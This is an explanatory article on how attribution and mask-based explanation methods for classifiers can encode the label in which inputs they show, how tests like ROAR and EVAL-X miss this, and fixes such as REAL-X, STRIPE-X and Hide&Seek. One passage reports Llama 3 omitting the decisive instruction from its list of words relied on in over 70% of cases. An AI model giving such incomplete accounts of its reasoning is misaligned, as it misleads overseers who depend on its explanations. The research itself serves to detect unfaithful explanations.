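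### A code in the top row

Suppose a network called the selector takes a whole MNIST image and classifies the digit. It then leaves one pixel in the top row visible: the first pixel for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on up to the tenth for a 9. It sets all the other pixels to −1, a value that no real pixel has, to mark them as hidden. The top row of an MNIST image is blank, so the visible pixel is always black. A second network, the predictor, receives only this masked image, but it can identify the digit from the pixel's position.

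If the selector recognises 97% of held-out digits, the predictor gets 97% of them right. An analyst who saw only this figure might report that one pixel is enough to recognise a digit, and most of the earlier tests would not correct the mistake. The selector doesn't use a new image's label, so changing that label doesn't change the mask. A selector trained on shuffled labels would learn nothing that carries over to new images, so accuracy on them would fall to about 10%, far below the real result. These tests correctly detect that the masks are related to the class, but the relation comes from the selector's choice of pixel, and the pixel's value gives no information about the digit.

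A simple way to expose the code is to give the predictor the same pixel from every image, which reduces its accuracy to chance. The analyst could also paint over the pixel in the original image, as in the previous section, and see whether the classifier's decision changes.

### Selectors and predictors trained together

Nobody would design such a code on purpose, but ordinary training can produce one. L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) are two methods that train a selector and a predictor together. INVASE works as follows:

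1. The selector takes the whole image and gives each pixel a probability of being visible.
2. The method draws a mask s from these probabilities, with sⱼ = 1 for a visible pixel and sⱼ = 0 for a hidden one.
3. The predictor takes the masked image m(x, s) and gives a probability for each class.
4. Training adjusts both networks to increase the average of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · (number of visible pixels),

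where q(y | m(x, s)) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, and λ is the price of showing a pixel. L2X has no such price and instead limits the number of visible pixels to k. After training, the selector can explain a new image in a single pass, which is much faster than testing many altered copies of it.

The objective rewards accurate predictions from few pixels, whether the predictor uses the pixels' values or their positions. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that an ideal pair of networks will therefore use a code. If the image fully determines the label, and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution shows at most one pixel per image. The proof counts the available masks. An image of d pixels has

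C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, J)

masks with at most J visible pixels, and the selector needs a different one for each class. For 784 pixels and J = 1 there are 785 masks, far more than the ten that digits require. The selector could use the spare ones to convey how sure it is, with 78 levels of confidence for each digit.

When Jethani and colleagues limited L2X to one pixel, its predictor recognised 96.0% of MNIST digits, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the complete images. A predictor could not reach this accuracy from the brightness of a fixed pixel. The pixel would nearly always be either black or white, so the predictor could give only two different answers, which would be right for little more than a fifth of the images.

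### Leaving out the input that matters most

A selector can also use an important input to choose what to show, without showing that input. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin in the blood indicates heart damage. If the troponin result is abnormal, a heart scan may be the most useful further information, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the result to choose which image to show. The choice of image then reveals the troponin result to the predictor, so the explanation never has to include troponin, even though it matters for every patient.

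They proved that this omission is also optimal for joint training when each branch of such a decision uses a different set of inputs, because it avoids the penalty for selecting one more input. They then tested this on three artificial data sets with 11 inputs, where the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others affected the label. L2X, INVASE and a third jointly trained method selected the eleventh input in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it was always relevant.

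A mask that looks sensible can also reveal the class by its shape. Suppose a mask shows exactly the white strokes of a three. Those pixels would also be white in many eights, so their values hardly distinguish the two digits. The three differs in having no strokes on the left, but the mask hides that area. A viewer recognises the three from the outline of the mask. To avoid this, the mask would also have to show the dark pixels where an eight has its left-hand strokes.

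### Heatmaps for a chosen class

Labels can also enter a heatmap through the class the analyst chooses to explain. Take a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixels and outputs "three" if the sum is positive and "eight" if it is negative. A common type of heatmap shows how much brightening each pixel would raise the score for the chosen class. For "three" this heatmap is the weights w, and for "eight" it is −w, whatever the image. If the analyst chooses each image's own label, all the threes get one heatmap and all the eights get its negative. The two groups look different even though the classifier applies the same weights to every image. Randomising the weights, as in the sanity checks for saliency maps, would change both heatmaps but leave the two groups just as separate.

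In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues call a method class-dependent if its attributions change with the class it is asked to explain. They prove three results about such methods. Let T(x, c) be the top-scoring part of image x when the analyst asks about class c, and let F be the true probability of a label given what is visible. The first result is that, for some methods and some data,

E[ log F(y | T(x, y)) ] > E[ log F(y | x) ],

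where E is the average over all images and y is the true label. This is the result mentioned in the first section, that part of an input can appear to predict the label better than the whole.

Their proof uses two inputs, which could be patches of an image. The brightness of one patch, x₁, varies evenly between 0 and 1, and that of the other, x₂, is always ½. The label is A with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2 and otherwise B. The method shows whichever patch makes the true label look more likely. If x₁ is 0.1, the full image gives A a probability of 30%. When the label is A, the method shows only x₂, and a viewer gives A 50%. When the label is B, it shows only x₁, and a viewer correctly gives B 70%. The chosen patch never makes the true label look less likely than the full image does, and often makes it look more likely. Over all images, the average log-probability of the true label is −0.55 with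 the chosen patch and −0.65 with both.

The second result, also mentioned there, is that this cannot happen if the choice of pixels ignores the true label:

E[ log F(y | T(x)) ] ≤ E[ log F(y | x) ].

The method then computes the visible part from the image alone, and no processing of an image can add information about its label.

An obvious remedy is to ask about the predicted class, ŷ, which the classifier also computes from the image alone. The average can then no longer exceed that of the full image. But the third result is that for individual images it is still possible that

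F(ŷ | T(x, ŷ)) > F(ŷ | x).

The patient whose estimated risk of readmission rises from 55% to 80% when "denies" is missing from the hospital note is another example. If the classifier predicts readmission, a heatmap for that class can leave out "denies" even when nobody knows whether the patient was readmitted. Among patients with a true risk of 55%, a forecast of 80% gives an average log-probability of −0.85, compared with −0.69 for the correct forecast. The forecast from the highlighted words is therefore worse than the forecast from the full note for these patients, but a doctor who reads only those words will still overestimate the risk.

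Jethani and colleagues propose judging a selection by how well it preserves the probabilities of all classes. Their method SHAP-KL is a variant of SHAP, a popular method that scores an input by the average effect of adding it to random selections of the others. SHAP-KL gives a selection s the value

v(s) = −KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | xₛ) ),

where KL measures how far the probabilities based on the selection are from those based on the whole input. It is zero if they are the same. In the readmission example, a selection that suggests 80% has a value of −0.16, and one that restores the correct 55% has a value of 0. The word "denies" therefore earns a high score, although it counts against the predicted class. A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains a network to estimate these scores.

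### Three clinical data sets

Jethani and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by comparing ten methods on three medical tasks. These were detecting a fault in the heart's electrical conduction from heart tracings, grading eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, and predicting readmission within 30 days from hospital discharge notes. For each method, they kept only the top-scoring n% of every input and had a separate network predict the label from what remained.

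When explaining the true label, many class-dependent methods did better with part of the input than with all of it on all three data sets. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL generally did not, although FastSHAP-KL slightly exceeded the full input on the retinal photographs and SHAP-KL did so on the discharge notes. The second result implies that this slight excess must be an error of the predicting network, so it gives some idea of how large such errors are. The excess for the class-dependent methods was larger, which suggests that most of it was due to label leakage.

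The results were less clear for explanations of the predicted class. The table gives the log-probability of the true label, averaged over all values of n, so values closer to zero are better. The first three methods take all classes into account, and the others explain the predicted class.

| Method | Heart tracings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
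| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | training failed |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not applicable |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

The theory implies that the best possible method by this measure takes all classes into account, but existing methods that do so are not reliably better. REAL-X, explained below, came first on the heart tracings and second to last on the retinal photographs. On the discharge notes, LIME and SHAP-S narrowly beat SHAP-KL, though the margins of error overlap. For an analyst who already uses the predicted class, these results are not a strong reason to switch.

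Jethani and colleagues also defend heatmaps for a single class, provided the analyst uses the same class for every image. For example, someone designing an antibiotic may want to know which parts of each molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria growing. For images of threes and eights, the analyst can compute every heatmap for "three". In the weighted-sum example, all images would then get the same heatmap, which correctly shows that the classifier treats them alike. A reader who wants to understand one prediction should also look at the heatmaps for the other classes, but that may be unrealistic when there are many classes.

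### Retraining on the masked images

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is one of several proposed tests for masks. It trains a new network on masked images and measures its accuracy. Retraining avoids the problem that blacked-out squares caused in the previous section, but the new network can also learn any code in the masks. Jethani and colleagues describe the test as keeping only the pixels that the mask selects. In that case, the code in the top row would get an almost perfect result.

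*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes the opposite version of ROAR, which hides the selected pixels and retrains the network on the rest. If the explanation is good, the remaining pixels should contain nothing useful to the network. This version would catch the code in the top row, because the digit itself stays visible.

However, ROAR fails to detect masks that leave out a troponin-like input. In an example by Puli and colleagues, an image has three independent inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c = 1, the label equals a 90% of the time, and if c = 0, it equals b 90% of the time. Suppose the mask shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never c. When c = 1, the remaining inputs are b and c. The label doesn't depend on b in this case, and c alone doesn't help predict it. The same holds with a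 and b exchanged when c = 0. The retrained network therefore does no better than chance, and ROAR gives the mask the best possible score even though it always leaves out c, which matters for every image.

### A predictor trained on random masks

A predictor can't learn a code if the masks it trains on are unrelated to the images. Jethani and colleagues used this idea in EVAL-X, which they introduced in 2021. They train a predictor on masks that show each pixel with a probability of one half, regardless of the image, so it learns to estimate the label from the values of the visible pixels. They then give it the masks they want to test.

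REAL-X, their fix for joint training, uses the same kind of predictor from the start. The selector learns to choose pixels that help this predictor, but the predictor never adjusts to the selector's choices. To check that any improvement came from separate training, they also built BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains the two networks together. The table gives the percentage of MNIST digits recognised from each method's masks.

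| Method | With the method's own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's 11.4% is about the score from always answering "1", the most common digit. The difference between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence that separate training helps.

They also tried the methods on chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the masks for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This supports using REAL-X to find signs of the disease, but the radiologists did not judge what the classifier relied on.

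EVAL-X has a practical weakness with very small masks. Random masks on 784 pixels nearly always show between 350 and 434 of them, so the predictor almost never trains on an image with one visible pixel. This may partly explain L2X's very low score. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separately trained networks, one for each possible subset of the 11 inputs, and found only small differences. That is reassuring for small tables, but it doesn't show that one network can handle every mask of an image.

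The other weakness is more basic, and the three-input example shows it. Someone who sees only that a = 1 should give label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The mask that shows a or b, depending on c, selects the informative input every time and gets an EVAL-X score of

0.9 · log 0.7 + 0.1 · log 0.3 = −0.44.

A mask that always shows input a contains no code, but it scores only −0.61. The best score, −0.33, requires showing both c and the relevant input. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, because the visible values then predict as well as the complete image. But if a mask can show only one input, it cannot reach the best score, and the encoding mask scores highest.

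### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding by comparing what the visible values say about the label with what the choice to show them adds. Let v be a set of pixels and x_v their values. Let E_v be 1 if the method shows exactly the set v for this image, and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if there is some collection of masked images, which together occur with a probability above zero, such that for each of them

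y and E_v are dependent, given x_v = a,

where a stands for the visible values. It follows that

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

In the top row, a black fourth pixel gives the digit 3 a probability of about 10%, but knowing that the selector selected this pixel raises it to about 97%. In the three-input example, a = 1 suggests label 1 with a probability of 0.7, and knowing that the method selected a raises this to 0.9. The mask that also shows c varies between images but does not encode, because the visible value of c fully explains the selection.

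To measure encoding, they use the mutual information between E_v and y, which is zero when neither says anything about the other:

φ = average of I(E_v ; y | x_v = a).

Their test, STRIPE-X, subtracts this from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ,

with α = 20 in their experiments. If α is large enough, an encoding explanation scores below any explanation that does not encode. It also scores below someone who knows only how common each class is, which is −0.69 for two equally common classes. But how large α has to be depends on how strongly the explanation encodes, so for any fixed α a slight code can escape. Estimating φ also requires training further networks, and their errors can distort the score.

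Puli and colleagues tried the three tests on images made of four patches. The two patches on the left were red or blue, and the two on the right were photographs of cats or dogs. The colour determined which photograph gave the label. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant photograph | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
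| Always the bottom photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position gives the class | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best suggests the predicted class | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The relevant photograph without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations the highest score. EVAL-X ranks the same two above the bottom photograph, which is a non-encoding explanation. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones.

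They then ran REAL-X on these images and limited it to one patch. On every image it selected the relevant photograph and left out the colour, so it encoded too. Separate training stops the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still base its choice on an input it leaves out. In the 2021 experiments, REAL-X could select as many of the 11 inputs as it needed, and it always included the deciding input. Forcing an explanation to be very small can therefore cause encoding even with a method designed to prevent it.

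The problem also occurs in explanations by language models. Puli and colleagues wrote short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. They asked Meta's Llama 3 to judge each review's opinion of the film and list the words it had relied on, including every word that had affected its selection. In more than 70% of cases, the model picked the correct adjective but left the ending off its list, even though the ending determined which one was correct. The explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the −0.69 that guessing would score.

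In all these tests, y can be either the label or the classifier's decision, and Puli and colleagues note that researchers often mix up the two. To explain a classifier, the analyst should use its decisions, because a test that uses labels only shows whether the visible pixels predict the label. Even then, passing the test only shows that the visible pixels predict the decisions, which could be because both are related to the label.

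### Filling hidden pixels with random values

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, train a selector and a predictor together but try to prevent the predictor from seeing which inputs are hidden. The selector gives each input j a number mⱼ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ,

where xⱼ is the real value and x̂ⱼ is a random draw from the values that input j takes across the data set. For mⱼ = 0, the predictor sees a perfectly ordinary value that has nothing to do with this image. The code in the top row would fail completely, because a random draw for a top-row pixel is black, just like the real value. Training also penalises large values of mⱼ, lightly at first and more heavily later on, so that the networks learn to predict well before they have to economise.

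In tests on artificial data with 11 inputs, one input determined which of the others mattered. Hide&Seek and REAL-X typically identified this input in 100% of cases, INVASE in about 51% and L2X in about 58%. Ellinson and colleagues had predicted about 50% for methods that fill hidden inputs with a fixed value, because the deciding input was negative half of the time and the selector could hide it in those cases, letting the fixed value stand for "negative". If INVASE had always selected this input, it would have found over 99% of all relevant inputs on these data sets, so this encoding explains nearly all of its misses.

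Hide&Seek also took only about 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. The results were more mixed on real credit-card records with artificial labels, where many inputs were strongly correlated. Hide&Seek beat the other two on all three tasks with a deciding input, but on one task without such an input it found only 67% of the relevant inputs, while INVASE found all of them.

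Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible if every input were either fully visible or fully hidden, and if the random values were drawn to fit the visible ones. Their method meets neither condition, because it blends real and random values and draws each random value separately. In a photograph, separate draws would produce speckle that a predictor might use to detect hidden areas. They found no leakage in tests with correlations of up to 0.9 between inputs, but these tests had only 11 inputs.

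The argument also treats the choice of visible inputs as fixed, but the selector chooses them based on the image. Suppose part of every image is static, with each pixel randomly black or white. The selector could show only the white pixels of the static for a three and only the black ones for an eight. After random filling, about 75% of the static would be white for a three and 25% for an eight, so the predictor could infer the class from pixels that are unrelated to the digit. The selector would have to show many pixels to do this, which the penalty discourages but does not rule out.

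Ellinson and colleagues compared five methods on MNIST threes and eights by displaying the four patches of 3×3 pixels that each method found most important. Only Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left-hand side, where an eight has strokes and a three has none. A mask of a three's white strokes would leave this area out. The comparison relies on looking at example images. A stronger test would give the masks to an EVAL-X predictor and measure how well it recognises the digits.
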